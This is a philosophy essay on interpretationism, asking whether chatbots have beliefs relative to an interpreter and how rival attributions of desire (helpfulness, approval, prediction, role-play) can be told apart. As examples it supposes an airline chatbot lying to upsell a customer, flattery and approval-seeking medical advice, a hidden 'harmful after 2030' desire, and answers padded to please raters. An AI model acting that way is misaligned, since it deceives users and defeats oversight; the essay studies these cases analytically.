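Tractability is hard to measure partly because a derivation that is easy for someone with enough knowledge, time and computing power may be too hard for everyone else. Most people can't work out in their heads which day of the week a date in 1850 fell on, but anyone who has learned the trick can do it in seconds. If having beliefs depends on how easily an interpreter can use them to make predictions, a chatbot might have beliefs for one interpreter and none for another.

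### An argument for relativity

We can set out the argument in five steps:

1. A system has beliefs and desires if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well.
2. How good an explanation is depends partly on how easy its predictions are to derive.
3. How easy they are to derive depends on the interpreter.
4. Some interpreters differ so much that attributing beliefs and desires to the same system is a good explanation for one and not for another.
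5. The same system therefore has beliefs and desires for one interpreter and not for the other.

The first two steps come from Lederman and Mahowald's version of interpretationism, and the third is hard to deny. The fourth looks plausible too. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on jbkjr's 2021 post *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, expects programmers to anthropomorphise a laptop much less than other people do, because they better understand how it works.

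But a programmer doesn't find it any harder than other people to work out what a laptop would do if it "wanted" something. She just has another explanation that she also finds easy to use. The fourth step therefore seems to depend on whether having a better explanation rules out one that would otherwise be good enough.

### Three interpreters of one language model

Suppose three interpreters try to predict what a language model will write about Lu, the professor of French history. The first is an ordinary user, the second is an engineer with good interpretability tools for studying what happens inside the network, and the third has unlimited computing power. All three can predict the gist of most replies from what the model seems to believe about Lu, but they differ in how quickly they can use an explanation that attributes no beliefs to it.

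If the model has 100 billion weights, calculating the probabilities for one token takes roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations. At one operation per second, the user would need more than 6,000 years. The other times in the table are invented.

| Interpreter | Prediction from beliefs | Prediction without beliefs |
|---|---:|---:|
| User | 15 seconds | Over 6,000 years per token |
| Engineer | 15 seconds | 1 hour |
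| Unlimited predictor | No time | No time |

Running the model would give the engineer only one reply at a time. The unlimited predictor can calculate the probability of every possible reply to every possible prompt, so the predictor's explanation covers everything the user's does and is more accurate.

If an explanation only has to meet a fixed standard, all three interpreters should agree that the model has beliefs, because explaining it by beliefs is just as accurate and at least as easy for the unlimited predictor as for the user. If an explanation fails whenever the interpreter has a better one, the model has beliefs for the user and probably for the engineer, but not for the unlimited predictor. Only the second reading allows a system to have beliefs for one interpreter but not for another with more computing power. On the first reading, the problem cases are weaker interpreters, such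 as a toddler who can't yet use people's beliefs to work out what they will do.

The post by jbkjr accepts that whether a system is an agent depends on the observer, but holds that how well the intentional stance works for a given observer is an objective fact. This relativity isn't arbitrary. Whether a shelf is within reach depends on who is reaching, but nobody can reach it just by deciding that they can. However, the unlimited predictor could predict the user's actions, as well as the model's, from physics alone. If that is enough to show that the model has no beliefs, then the user has none either.

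### Dennett's Martians

Robert Nozick raised this problem for Dennett by imagining Martians who understand people as completely as a clever engineer understands a thermostat. They see Wall Street only as clouds of particles, but they can predict the Dow Jones index's closing figure days in advance without needing to treat anyone as having beliefs. Dennett thought it would be "intolerable" if a creature were a believer from one observer's point of view but not from a cleverer observer's. He replied that we can choose whether to use the intentional stance, but that its success or failure is an objective fact.

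In Dennett's main example, a stockbroker telephones an order for 500 shares of General Motors. The Martians predict every movement of the broker's fingers and every vibration of his vocal cords. But he could have placed the same order with countless other movements, and so could countless other people, with almost the same effect on the market. Dennett says Martians who don't see this have missed a real pattern.

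He then imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and a human. They hear Mrs Gardner on the telephone with her husband, who is coming home within the hour with his boss, and she asks him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction only after calculating, among many other things, how the car will brake to avoid a collision five miles away, so the human's success looks like magic to the Martian.

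Dennett points out a flaw in this story. By competing against the human, the Martian already treats her as someone with beliefs. He concludes that any beings who make predictions and communicate have to use the intentional stance on themselves, so they would have the idea of belief even if they failed to apply it to us.

It is less clear that the Martians have missed any facts. If they can also calculate what would have happened had the broker used his other hand, they know that the order would have gone through anyway. What they lack is a reason to group the two cases together. The unlimited predictor is in a similar position with the language model. To find the probability that it will recommend Lu for translating a French letter, she has to add up the probabilities of all the replies that do so:

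P(recommends Lu) = sum of P(reply) over every reply that recommends Lu

The interpreter can't tell which replies to include unless she knows what they mean. But she only needs to understand the words, which she can do without attributing beliefs to the model.

Dennett's treatment of a lectern also raises a difficulty for his view. He rejects the suggestion that the lectern stays put because it wants to remain at the centre of the civilised world and believes it is there. One of his reasons is that we already knew the lectern would do nothing, so the attribution gives us no new power to predict. But the Martians already know what people will do, so attributing beliefs to people gives them no new predictions either. His better reason is that we chose the lectern's beliefs and desires to fit what we knew it would do. The human in the contest, by contrast, worked out what would happen from a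 single phone call.

### Patterns in 900 dots

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) gave a more exact test for whether a pattern is real. He printed six pictures, each with ten rows of 90 dots. The program that made them alternated ten black dots with ten white ones to form five black squares, and added varying amounts of random noise. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If a shorter description would let the receiver reproduce the picture exactly, the picture contains a pattern. For the clearest picture, we can write a shorter description by stating the rule and listing the few dots that break it. In the noisiest, the squares have disappeared, and stating the rule only makes the description longer.

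Two of the pictures have 25 per cent noise. If this means that a quarter of the dots are the wrong colour, there are 225 exceptions. Giving the position of one dot among 900 takes about 10 bits, so listing all the exceptions takes 2,250 bits, which is far more than sending the whole picture. But there are better ways to encode the exceptions. If a proportion *q* of the dots are wrong, the most efficient code needs about this many bits:

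900 × (−*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*))

If we suppose that stating the rule takes another 50 bits, the totals are:

| Dots in the wrong colour | Rule and list of positions | Rule and best code |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1% | 140 bits | 123 bits |
| 10% | 950 bits | 472 bits |
| 25% | 2,300 bits | 780 bits |
| 50% | 4,550 bits | 950 bits |

At 25 per cent noise, the black squares are therefore still a real pattern, although someone who knew only the first method would think otherwise. Dennett allows for this by saying that a pattern is real if a shorter description exists, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". The pattern also doesn't have to be visible to anyone. If we turned the dots into a string of letters and digits, the order would still be there, although most people wouldn't see it.

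By this test, the patterns in a chatbot's behaviour don't depend on the interpreter. But a short description can still be hard to use. The game of Life has only two rules, and Dennett describes how someone could build a chess-playing computer in it out of about 10 trillion cells. An observer who recognised the computer could predict its next move by looking for a good chess move, instead of calculating the state of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps.

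How much calculation is worthwhile depends on who has to do it. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one and makes few. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Jones is right 75 per cent of the time and makes 60 one-dollar bets a minute at even odds. Brown is right 95 per cent of the time but can make only six. On average, Jones wins $30 a minute and Brown $5.40. If a computer lets Brown bet as fast as Jones, he wins $54 a minute. Both patterns are real in either case, but Brown's is the better one to bet on only if he can calculate fast enough.

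An interpretationist can therefore use *Real Patterns* to reject the argument for relativity, by requiring a shorter description instead of an easy derivation. But this requirement may be too weak. Treating ELIZA as curious about its users might give a slightly shorter description of its replies than listing them word for word, although the program's keyword rules explain them much better.

*Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) also argues that the way data scientists work undermines the justification for treating a high-level model as a compressed description of a system's detailed behaviour. Pictures made of dots certainly differ from people here. The short description of a picture lets us restore every dot, but "she wants coffee" is short largely because it leaves out nearly everything about how she will move.

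### Choosing a standard interpreter

An interpretationist who wants to keep tractability could instead specify whose effort counts. Byrne points out that a theory can tie facts to an observer's judgment without making them relative. Suppose something is morally good if and only if an ideally impartial human would judge it good. Someone from another society who disagrees with this observer is then wrong. Similarly, we could say that a system has beliefs only if attributing them is easy enough for a normal adult without special equipment. Even the unlimited predictor would have to agree that the language model meets this standard.

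This choice may seem parochial, and Dennett didn't want the difference between believers and other systems to depend on human limitations. But we readily accept other concepts that depend on facts about humans. Whether a mushroom is edible depends on human digestion, so a death cap is inedible even if a slug can eat it. If Martians had a concept of belief based on their own abilities, we could disagree with them about who has "beliefs" without either side being wrong. It is harder to accept that our most important beliefs and desires are real only by a standard that happens to suit human brains.

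### Beliefs and tectonic plates

Goldstein and Lederman, who attribute a chatbot's beliefs to the instance and not the model, call their view objective interpretationism. They compare psychology with geology. Tectonic plates are real if and only if the best geological theory needs them to explain what geologists observe. Psychologists have to explain behaviour, so beliefs and desires are real if and only if the best theory of behaviour includes them. Someone who could predict every earthquake from the motion of particles wouldn't need the concept of plates, but we wouldn't conclude that plates don't exist.

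Appealing to the best theory avoids relativity to an interpreter only if we can say what makes a theory best without mentioning anyone's limitations. The answer would again depend on who is interpreting if ease of use counted. But if only accuracy and power count, a complete physical theory would do better than both geology and psychology. Goldstein and Lederman therefore need another criterion, such as whether a theory groups together cases that have little in common physically, like the many ways to order 500 shares.

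A critic can also object that geologists infer plates as the cause of mountains, which rise when plates push against each other. An interpretationist who says nothing about a system's inner workings, by contrast, seems to say only that it behaves as if it had beliefs. Goldstein and Lederman can reply that we infer beliefs as causes too, even if we don't claim they are structured representations inside the system.

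Dennett's account of causes supports this reply. A sign saying "Free Lunch" is more likely to draw a crowd in New York than in Tokyo, because more people in New York will believe that lunch is free. We can test this by changing the sign. What people take it to mean will predict the size of the crowd better than its colour. We can test a chatbot in the same way. Its answers should change if we tell it that Lu works on Chinese history, but stay much the same if we only reword what we said before.

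But the comparison with geology also suggests that we should look inside the system. Geologists study how earthquake waves travel through the Earth as well as what happens at the surface. Goldstein and Lederman treat behaviour as the only psychological data, so they exclude the corresponding evidence about a brain or a network. The comparison gives us good reason to think that beliefs can be as real as tectonic plates, but no reason to ignore how Block's lookup machine works.

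### What better interpretability would change

Lederman and Mahowald's comparison with neuroscience suggests that better interpretability won't weaken the case for attributing beliefs to language models. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, offers some support for this. He calls belief and desire "shallow" concepts, meaning that they depend less on a system's inner workings than some other mental concepts do. He also argues that when people have an account of a model's mechanism, they are often too quick to conclude that a psychological explanation is redundant.

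Whether better tools would change the answer depends on what they find. Suppose a new tool lets the engineer predict any reply from the weights in a second instead of an hour. The tool makes a rival explanation easier for her to use, but the model's behavior hasn't changed, so only someone who thinks beliefs are relative to the interpreter should say that the model's beliefs have disappeared.

The tool might instead find a state inside the network that changes when the model reads that Lu knows French, and that guides all its later answers about her. This would explain how the belief works and strengthen the case that the model has one. Goldstein and Levinstein use interpretability research this way, to support the claim that language models have internal representations.

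A third possibility is that researchers discover a simple rule that anyone can apply and that predicts the same answers better than beliefs do. They would then be like an animist who learns about gravitation. The attitude explanation would turn out to have been worse for every interpreter, even before the discovery. This would be a serious problem for Lederman and Mahowald if a better rival defeats an explanation.

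Some philosophers expect something similar to happen with people. Paul Churchland thinks neuroscience will find a pattern so much better than beliefs and desires that scientists will stop explaining people in those terms. Dennett replies that a sufficiently detailed account of the brain is bound to predict more, but may be too cumbersome to be worth using. He thinks Churchland could be right but wouldn't bet on it. Betting against such a replacement is riskier for language models, because researchers can read every weight, change any of them and rerun the same conversation. They therefore have a better chance than neuroscientists of finding a simple rule, if there is one.

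Interpretability could also make explanations in terms of beliefs and desires more useful. Shah asks why we should expect such an explanation to keep working in circumstances unlike those we have observed. In reply, jbkjr agrees that we need further assumptions about how the system works. Suppose an engineer finds that a model keeps track of facts about people in short conversations but not in long ones. The engineer can then tell the user when to stop relying on what the model seems to believe.

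### How good is good enough?

Even if everyone agreed on a standard interpreter, we still wouldn't know how good an explanation has to be for a system to count as having beliefs. Dennett imagines improving a thermostat bit by bit. It gets an eye that can see people shivering, an ear so that they can tell it they are cold, and enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December. It learns to choose its fuel and buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition gives it more ways to learn about the temperature or to act, but no single one seems to turn it from a switch into a believer.

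This is vagueness, which is different from relativity. There may be no exact height at which a person becomes tall, but that doesn't make someone tall for one observer and short for another. Similarly, the user and the unlimited predictor could agree on everything about the improved thermostat, including whose effort counts, and still both be unsure whether to say it has beliefs.

Shevlin suggests that we stop treating belief as all or nothing. He proposes that language models may be "minimal cognitive agents", with belief-like and desire-like states that come in degrees and vary along several dimensions. We could then attribute something like belief to them without treating them as equivalent to either people or much simpler systems. These degrees differ from degrees of confidence. A system might count as a believer only to a small degree and still assign a probability of 99 per cent to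 rain.

If belief has several dimensions, we can't always say which of two systems has more of it. A dog's beliefs, such as where its owner keeps the food, may stay the same for years but cover only a few subjects. A chatbot may seem to have beliefs about almost everything but contradict itself in the next conversation. The dog does better on stability and the chatbot on range, and we can't work out how to weigh the two from the idea that belief comes in degrees.

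Describing systems this way would remove much of the disagreement between interpreters. The unlimited predictor could accept that attributing certain beliefs to a chatbot correctly predicts 80 per cent of its answers on a subject and takes an ordinary person 15 seconds, even though she doesn't need to attribute beliefs herself. She and the user would no longer have to agree on a threshold.

Some questions still call for a yes or no. If a chatbot tells a customer that a flight is full when it isn't, we may want to know whether it lied or made a mistake, which depends on whether it believed there were seats left. We would have to look at how it treated those seats in the rest of the conversation, for instance whether it offered one to the customer's friend, because knowing how far it counts as a believer in general won't tell us.

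## Whether rival interpretations leave a fact about what a system wants

An airline chatbot that wrongly tells a customer her flight is full may want to help her but believe there are no seats. Or it may know there are seats but want her to buy a more expensive ticket. Both explanations predict the same answer, so someone who is sure the chatbot has beliefs and desires may still not know which ones.

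In this case, we can probably find out by having an airline employee ask how many seats are left. But in other cases two explanations might do equally well however much we test them. Interpretationists then have to say whether there is any fact about what the system wants.

### Underdetermination and indeterminacy

A detective may have evidence that fits two suspects equally well, although only one of them is guilty. This is underdetermination, where one answer is correct but the evidence doesn't show which. Indeterminacy is more radical because there is no fact about which answer is correct.

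The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes the philosopher W. V. Quine's example of a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The linguist could translate the word as "rabbit" or as "undetached part of a rabbit". Pointing doesn't help, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at part of one. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to decide which of the speaker's expressions means "the same as", and that expression could also be translated as "part of the same animal as". Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right.

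For a representationalist, one of two rival interpretations of a chatbot may be correct even if no behaviour distinguishes them, because something inside the system could. Interpretationists can't say this if they think that having a desire is nothing more than being well explained by it. On their view, if two interpretations did equally well on accuracy, power and tractability in all possible circumstances, nothing would make one of them correct rather than the other, so complete underdetermination amounts to indeterminacy.

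### Changing a belief and a desire together

Interpretations can tie because we never observe beliefs separately from desires. Goldstein and Levinstein quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who defined the two together. Roughly, someone wants an outcome if she tends to do what would bring it about in a world where her beliefs were true. She believes something if she tends to do what would satisfy her desires in a world where that belief were true. This is like knowing only that *x* + *y* = 10, where we can choose any value for *x* as long as we adjust *y*.

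Consider the woman who takes an umbrella when she sees dark clouds. We can work out how good each option looks to her by multiplying the value she gives to each result by how likely she thinks it is:

value of an option = P(dry) × value of dry + P(wet) × value of wet

Here are four interpretations of her, with invented numbers.

| Interpretation | P(dry) with umbrella | P(dry) without | Value of dry | Value of wet | Umbrella | No umbrella | Rule |
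|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Ordinary | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | Choose the highest |
| Odd belief and odd desire | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | Choose the highest |
| Odd desire and odd rule | 0.9 | 0.3 | −1 | 0 | −0.9 | −0.3 | Choose the lowest |
| No preference | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Umbrella if cloudy |

All four interpretations predict that she takes the umbrella. On the second, she wants to get wet and thinks that umbrellas are a good way to do it. On the third, she wants to get wet and knows that umbrellas keep people dry, but she always does what will satisfy her desires least.

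More observation counts against the second interpretation. The woman keeps coming home dry, and if she learns from this as most people do, she will become more confident that umbrellas keep her dry. Once she puts the chance above 70 per cent, she should start leaving the umbrella at home. To save the interpretation, we would have to add that each dry walk makes her more certain that the next one will be wet. No observation counts against the third interpretation, because the odd desire and the odd rule cancel out in every situation.

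### What behaviour shows about rewards

Computer scientists face the same problem in inverse reinforcement learning, the task of inferring someone's goals from her behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each action an agent might take in each situation, and an agent behaves optimally if it gets the highest possible total over time.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions make a given pattern of behaviour optimal. There are usually a great many. One is a reward of the same amount, *c*, for everything. If each later reward counts for a fraction γ of the one before it, the agent's total is:

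*c* + γ*c* + γ²*c* + … = *c* / (1 − γ)

With *c* = 1 and γ = 0.9, the total is 10 whatever the agent does, so everything it could do is optimal.

An interpretationist can easily reject a constant reward function. If all of an agent's options are equally good for it, we can't predict what it will do, so the explanation has no power. One early method for inverse reinforcement learning has a similar effect, because it looks for the reward function on which the observed behaviour does better than the alternatives by the largest margin, and a constant reward makes that margin zero.

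Some of the other reward functions differ only in their scale. If we double all the rewards or add 5 to each, the agent has the same preferences as before, just as a room is no warmer when we measure it in Fahrenheit. Others differ in ways we haven't tested yet, and more power removes this kind of ambiguity. For example, a robot that always goes to the kitchen may want coffee or warmth, and we can find out which by moving the coffee machine.

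In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) identified an indeterminacy that remains even when an observer knows what a person would do in every situation. They divided the person into a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns the rewards into behaviour and includes all her biases and mistakes. The observer can't work out *R*, because for any reward function, some planner would produce exactly the same behaviour.

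For example, we can reverse both parts. If −*p* is the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, then:

(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*)

A rational agent with one set of desires behaves exactly like a perfectly anti-rational agent with the opposite set. The same is true if the agents make random errors. In the formula used to measure how goal-directed a mouse is, the probability of an action depends on e^(β*u*), where *u* is the action's utility and β is the mouse's competence. Changing the signs of both β and *u* does not change the probability.

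Choosing the simplest explanation generally does not settle which interpretation is correct. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the rewards. Reversing both takes only a few extra symbols, so the original and reversed descriptions are about equally long. This holds for any programming language that can express a minus sign easily, although someone could design a language in which the correct description was a single character.

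Armstrong and Mindermann also argued, less formally, that the simplest descriptions of a person are bad ones, such as that she wants nothing and just has a fixed response to every situation. A sensible description is longer because it has to include the size of each of her biases. In one experiment, for example, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann call this part of their argument a conjecture.

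Tractability gives us a better reason than simplicity to reject the interpretation that assigns a person fixed responses, because we can't write down her response to every situation unless we already know what she would do. It gives us little reason to reject the interpretation that treats her as anti-rational. To predict whether the woman will take her umbrella, we work out which choice would disappoint her most, and that is hardly harder than working out which would please her.

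Stalnaker's definitions provide a better answer. If wanting to get wet means tending to do what one thinks will get one wet, a woman who always does the opposite doesn't want to get wet. In the third interpretation, "desire" is just a label for what she avoids, as it was in Block's vending machine example for a state that did nothing to bring about its supposed object. But this answer depends on a link between desire and action that isn't in Lederman and Mahowald's final formula. It also doesn't rule out the second interpretation, in which the woman acts rationally given her beliefs.

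The choice between interpretations matters a lot to anyone trying to satisfy a system's desires. An assistant that made no assumptions about a person's rationality could not rule out any reward function, including the exact opposite of the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result to show that, whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function on which it falls short of the best outcome by at least half the largest possible amount.

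### Four things a chatbot might want

People who attribute desires to chatbots disagree about what chatbots want. Common suggestions are that a chatbot wants to predict the next word, to be helpful, to earn the user's approval or to play a character. All four seem to fit most of what a chatbot writes, because a helpful answer is usually also a likely continuation of the text, one the user approves of and one that suits the character of a helpful assistant.

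To test these suggestions, we have to define each one. A predictor wants to write the most likely continuation, judged by the documents used in a model's first training. According to Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, these include news articles, computer code and forum conversations. A helper wants users to get what they need, an approval-seeker wants them to like its answers, and a player wants to speak as the character in its instructions would. Under these definitions, any two of them would behave differently in at least one circumstance.

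| Pair | Circumstance | The first would | The second would |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor and helper | A user needs the next part of a program full of beginner's mistakes | Continue with similar mistakes | Write correct code |
| Predictor and approval-seeker | The user has joined a forum argument in which every reply is an insult | Write another insult | Write something the user will like |
| Predictor and player | The character's speech in a script has ended | Write the next speaker's lines | Stop |
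| Helper and approval-seeker | A user is proud of a business plan that will lose her savings | Point out the flaw | Praise the plan |
| Helper and player | A user talking to a pirate character says that she really does have chest pains | Tell her to call an ambulance | Answer as the pirate |
| Approval-seeker and player | A user who asked for a harsh critic is hurt by the criticism | Soften it | Stay harsh |

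A single test may still not be enough, because we can explain a surprising answer by attributing a different belief to the system instead of a different desire. If the chatbot praises the business plan, it may want to help and believe the plan is good. The Kempner Institute's *Using Cognitive Models to Reveal Value Trade-offs in Language Models* describes a way to study such cases with a model that other researchers had fitted to people's polite remarks. One of the model's parameters, φ, represents how much a speaker wants to appear informative (φ = 1) rather than kind (φ = 0).

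We can see the problem in a much simpler version with invented numbers. Suppose a chatbot has to call a user's poem "good" or "poor". It thinks the poem is good with probability *p*. Saying "good" has an informational value of *p* and a social value of 1, and saying "poor" has an informational value of 1 − *p* and no social value:

value of "good" = φ*p* + (1 − φ)

value of "poor" = φ(1 − *p*)

An honest chatbot that likes the poem might have φ = 1 and *p* = 0.9, which gives 0.9 for "good" and 0.1 for "poor". A flatterer that dislikes the poem might have φ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.1, which gives 0.55 for "good" and 0.45 for "poor", so both chatbots say "good". If a researcher asks about the poem when nobody's feelings are at stake, the social value disappears. The honest chatbot still prefers "good", by 0.9 to 0.1, but the flatterer prefers "poor", by 0.45 to 0.05.

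Requiring more power therefore lets us tell helpers from flatterers, if we assume that the chatbot's opinion of the poem stays the same when the audience changes. We can test this assumption too, for instance by asking the chatbot which of two poems it would choose for an anthology. Each further test makes it harder to change both the beliefs and the desires we attribute to the chatbot without contradicting its earlier behavior.

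Power can't help us choose between rival interpretations if someone redefines one of the desires to fit the results. Suppose a chatbot fails the predictor's tests by writing correct code, ignoring the insults and stopping at the end of its speech. A critic may reply that it wants to write whichever words its later training made most likely. Like the stone's belief that moving would be a disaster, this desire fits whatever the system does, and we can't use it to predict anything until we run the model.

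It can likewise become impossible to distinguish the player from the helper. If the chatbot drops the pirate role and tells the user to call an ambulance, we can say it is really a helpful assistant that sometimes pretends to be a pirate. Actors eventually go home, and we can see how they behave when they aren't performing. But if the chatbot would not stop playing the assistant in any circumstance, an interpretationist would have no reason to say it was only playing. An approval-seeker that wants the approval of a user who knows every consequence of its advice will also behave almost exactly as the helper does.

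Wanting approval for its own sake also differs from wanting it as a sign of having helped. The two desires lead to the same answers until the chatbot learns that approval can be a misleading sign. We could give it good evidence that a certain group of users likes bad medical advice. If it keeps giving them the advice they like, it probably wants approval for its own sake.

The four suggestions are also compatible. A doctor may want both to cure her patients and to be liked by them, and what she does when she can't do both shows how much each matters to her. A chatbot may also want both to help and to earn approval, although the instability that worries Goldstein and Levinstein could make it hard to say how much each matters to it.

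### Requiring rationality

Interpretationists have often tried to reduce the number of rival interpretations by requiring a system's attitudes to be rational. In Imperfect Cognitions' *the nature of representation interview* (2015), Robert Williams contrasts two versions of this principle of charity. Davidson's interpreter tries to see people as believing what is true and loving what is good. On Williams's reading, Lewis's interpreter tries to see them as responding rationally to their evidence and acting rationally on their beliefs and desires. Lewis's version does not favor an interpretation for attributing beliefs that are true but unjustified.

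If we have to interpret people as acting rationally, we can rule out the anti-rational interpretation of the woman with the umbrella. But if we applied this requirement strictly, we would have to say that someone who fails an exam she could have passed wanted to fail. So the requirement, like Davidson's principle of charity, has to apply to the interpretation as a whole.

Even then, rational action on its own doesn't settle what people believe and want. Pautz, in a review of Williams's book *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020), discusses Sally, an imaginary human ancestor without language. An enemy throws a rock at her and she jumps out of the way. The ordinary explanation is that she believes the rock is coming towards her and doesn't want it to hit her. But we could also say that she believes it is flying away, wants it to hit her, and thinks jumping aside will magically make it turn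 round. On both explanations, she does what she thinks will get her what she wants.

Williams excludes the second explanation by requiring Sally's beliefs and desires to be reasonable as well as consistent. Seeing the rock gives her a reason to believe it is coming. She also has a reason to want to avoid pain, and no reason to believe in magic. For Williams, the correct interpretation is the one that makes her most responsive to reasons, although she may still have some unreasonable beliefs.

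Williams thinks this extra requirement is needed to rule out a stranger interpretation. Everything a person can see or affect at a given time lies within a limited region, which he calls a bubble. We could interpret her as believing that the rest of the universe is empty. Her actions would make just as much sense, because they all aim to affect things inside the bubble. Williams would say that nobody with her evidence could reasonably believe this.

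In *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, Chalmers thinks there is an easier way to solve the bubble problem. Williams already assumes that a person's perceptions have definite content, for instance that two things are a metre apart. If she can use the same idea of a metre in thought, she can combine many such distances and think about an object 200 metres away, even if she can see only 100 metres. Her belief about the distant object gets its content from her perceptions, so we don't also have to ask whether the belief would be reasonable.

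A chatbot that only reads and writes text is in a very small bubble. We usually interpret it as believing that Paris is the capital of France, but we could also interpret it as believing only that people write "Paris" when someone asks for the capital of France. It will give the same answer either way. Williams's requirement gives us less reason to reject the second interpretation than it would for a person, because it isn't obviously unreasonable for something that has only ever received text to have beliefs only about text. Chalmers's solution helps only if the system perceives something besides text.

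The second interpretation is harder to use. To predict what the chatbot will tell someone who wants to visit the French parliament, we would have to work out what people write about parliaments, capitals and travel, which we would normally do by thinking about France. Some systems also do more than process text. Goldstein and Levinstein mention Google's PaLM-E, which combines a language model with a robotic limb that can find a bag of potato chips among other objects and pick it up. Beliefs about the word "chips" would not explain why the limb moves left when someone moves the bag to the left.

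### Preferring natural contents

Lewis suggested another restriction: prefer interpretations on which people think about fairly natural properties. Green is a more natural property than "green until 2030 and blue afterwards". Someone who says that grass is green has done nothing so far to show that she isn't thinking of the second property, but it would be perverse to interpret her that way. Lewis was confident that restrictions of some kind would solve the problem. He thought a proof that all the known restrictions together allowed two perfect but different interpretations would show only that we hadn't found all the restrictions yet.

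The same restriction rules out interpreting a chatbot as wanting to be "helpful until 2030 and harmful afterwards" if nothing in its behaviour suggests this desire. An interpretationist can also appeal to the criterion of power, since researchers can tell the chatbot that it is 2031 and see what it does. But they might not be able to convince it, and someone can always choose another date or a condition that nobody has thought of testing.

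In *Reply to Critics*, Williams (2021) derives the preference for natural properties from his requirement that people respond to reasons. A person who sees many green leaves can reasonably conclude that the next leaf will be green, because greenness, unlike "green until 2030 and blue afterwards", is the kind of property that can appear in a good explanation. If we interpret her as thinking about the second property, we portray her as worse at learning from what she sees.

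The philosopher Imogen Dickie tested this argument with a thought experiment. Sally sees red balls always turn upwards, but only because a demon with a tennis racket happens to have hit them that way. In her world, redness doesn't explain how balls move, so it seems to have no advantage over a strange property that fits the same balls. Williams replies that Sally's belief about red balls is still the best explanation of what she has seen, so she reasoned well from misleading evidence.

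Similarly, suppose the people who rate a chatbot's answers during training prefer long ones, and it starts to write long answers to everything. We might say that it wants to be helpful and has reasonably concluded that length helps, or that it just wants to write long answers. If we convince it that a user can read only one sentence at a time, the first explanation predicts a short answer and the second predicts another long one. We can therefore use power to separate the two explanations without appealing to naturalness.

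Naturalness can't help much in choosing between wanting to be helpful and wanting approval, since neither is an artificial property like the one that changes in 2030. Lewis measured the simplicity of a theory of a language by the length of its definitions in terms of fundamental physics, but nobody can write out such a definition of "helpful" or "approved of". Williams instead measures simplicity in the basic terms of the thinker's own inner language. To apply that standard to a chatbot's desires, we would need to know which concepts its network has, and the simplest ones may seem very strange to us.

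### Which desires are reasonable for a machine

Williams's requirement that desires be reasonable could settle more, but Chalmers doubts that desires have to be reasonable. We can easily imagine people with no moral concerns and understand them when we meet them, because their beliefs and desires still fit together. Someone who never learns from experience is only a little harder to imagine, but we can hardly imagine someone who never takes any means to her ends. Chalmers concludes that having attitudes depends much more on taking means to one's ends and drawing simple logical conclusions than on being moral or learning from experience.

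This seems right about particular people, although it doesn't show that we could drop the requirement altogether. We understand the amoral person because we can attribute so many ordinary beliefs and desires to him. If we also had to consider that he might want pain, hunger and failure and have magical beliefs about how to get them, we would have the same problem as with Sally and the rock.

A bigger problem with applying the requirement to machines is that we don't know what it would be reasonable for them to want. Pautz suggests that Sally's conscious experiences may be what makes it unreasonable for her to want severe pain, since feeling pain gives her a reason to want to avoid it. If a chatbot has no feelings, nothing of this kind makes it more reasonable for it to want to help people than to want to predict words. Dennett's list of basic desires, which includes survival, food and comfort,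 doesn't help either, because a chatbot doesn't eat and we can't assume that it wants to survive.

We might instead use a system's history to choose between interpretations. Williams relies on evolution to explain what Sally's perceptions are about, and Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training can do the same for language models, because it keeps the weights that work well and changes the others. But a chatbot's history suggests three of the same rival desires, since its initial training rewards predicting words, later training rewards answers that people prefer, and the developers may intend the result to be helpful. Also, we shouldn't assume that a system wants whatever its training rewarded.

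Armstrong and Mindermann think people understand each other because they share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how they are likely to go wrong. Observation can't provide these assumptions, because without them the observed behaviour fits every reward function equally well. The assumptions vary somewhat even among people. One study found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers.

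Still, some of the assumptions carry over to machines better than others. We can assume that a chatbot mostly does what it thinks will achieve its goals, because otherwise we couldn't attribute goals to it. We can also test whether it learns from what a user tells it. But when two sets of desires predict the same behaviour, we can't reject one on the grounds that no human would have it.

### Accepting some indeterminacy

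In *Real Patterns*, Dennett allowed that two interpretations of a person could differ substantially, and even make different predictions, with no deeper fact about which was right. Suppose we predict 100 of a chatbot's answers twice, first by assuming that it wants to help and then by assuming that it wants approval. Each interpretation predicts 90 answers correctly, but they fail on different ones, so they disagree on 20 answers and each is right on ten of those. If they remained equally accurate in every further test and were equally easy to use, Dennett would say that both described real patterns.

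Dennett expected ties between rival interpretations to become rarer as systems become more complex. We can connect the mechanism of a simple thermostat to a water tank or a train, and it will then control the water level or the speed. So nothing in the mechanism itself makes its "beliefs" be about temperature rather than water level or speed. Once the system can also see people shivering and order fuel, far fewer interpretations fit. Dennett thought only one interpretation might eventually fit in practice, though others would always be possible in principle.

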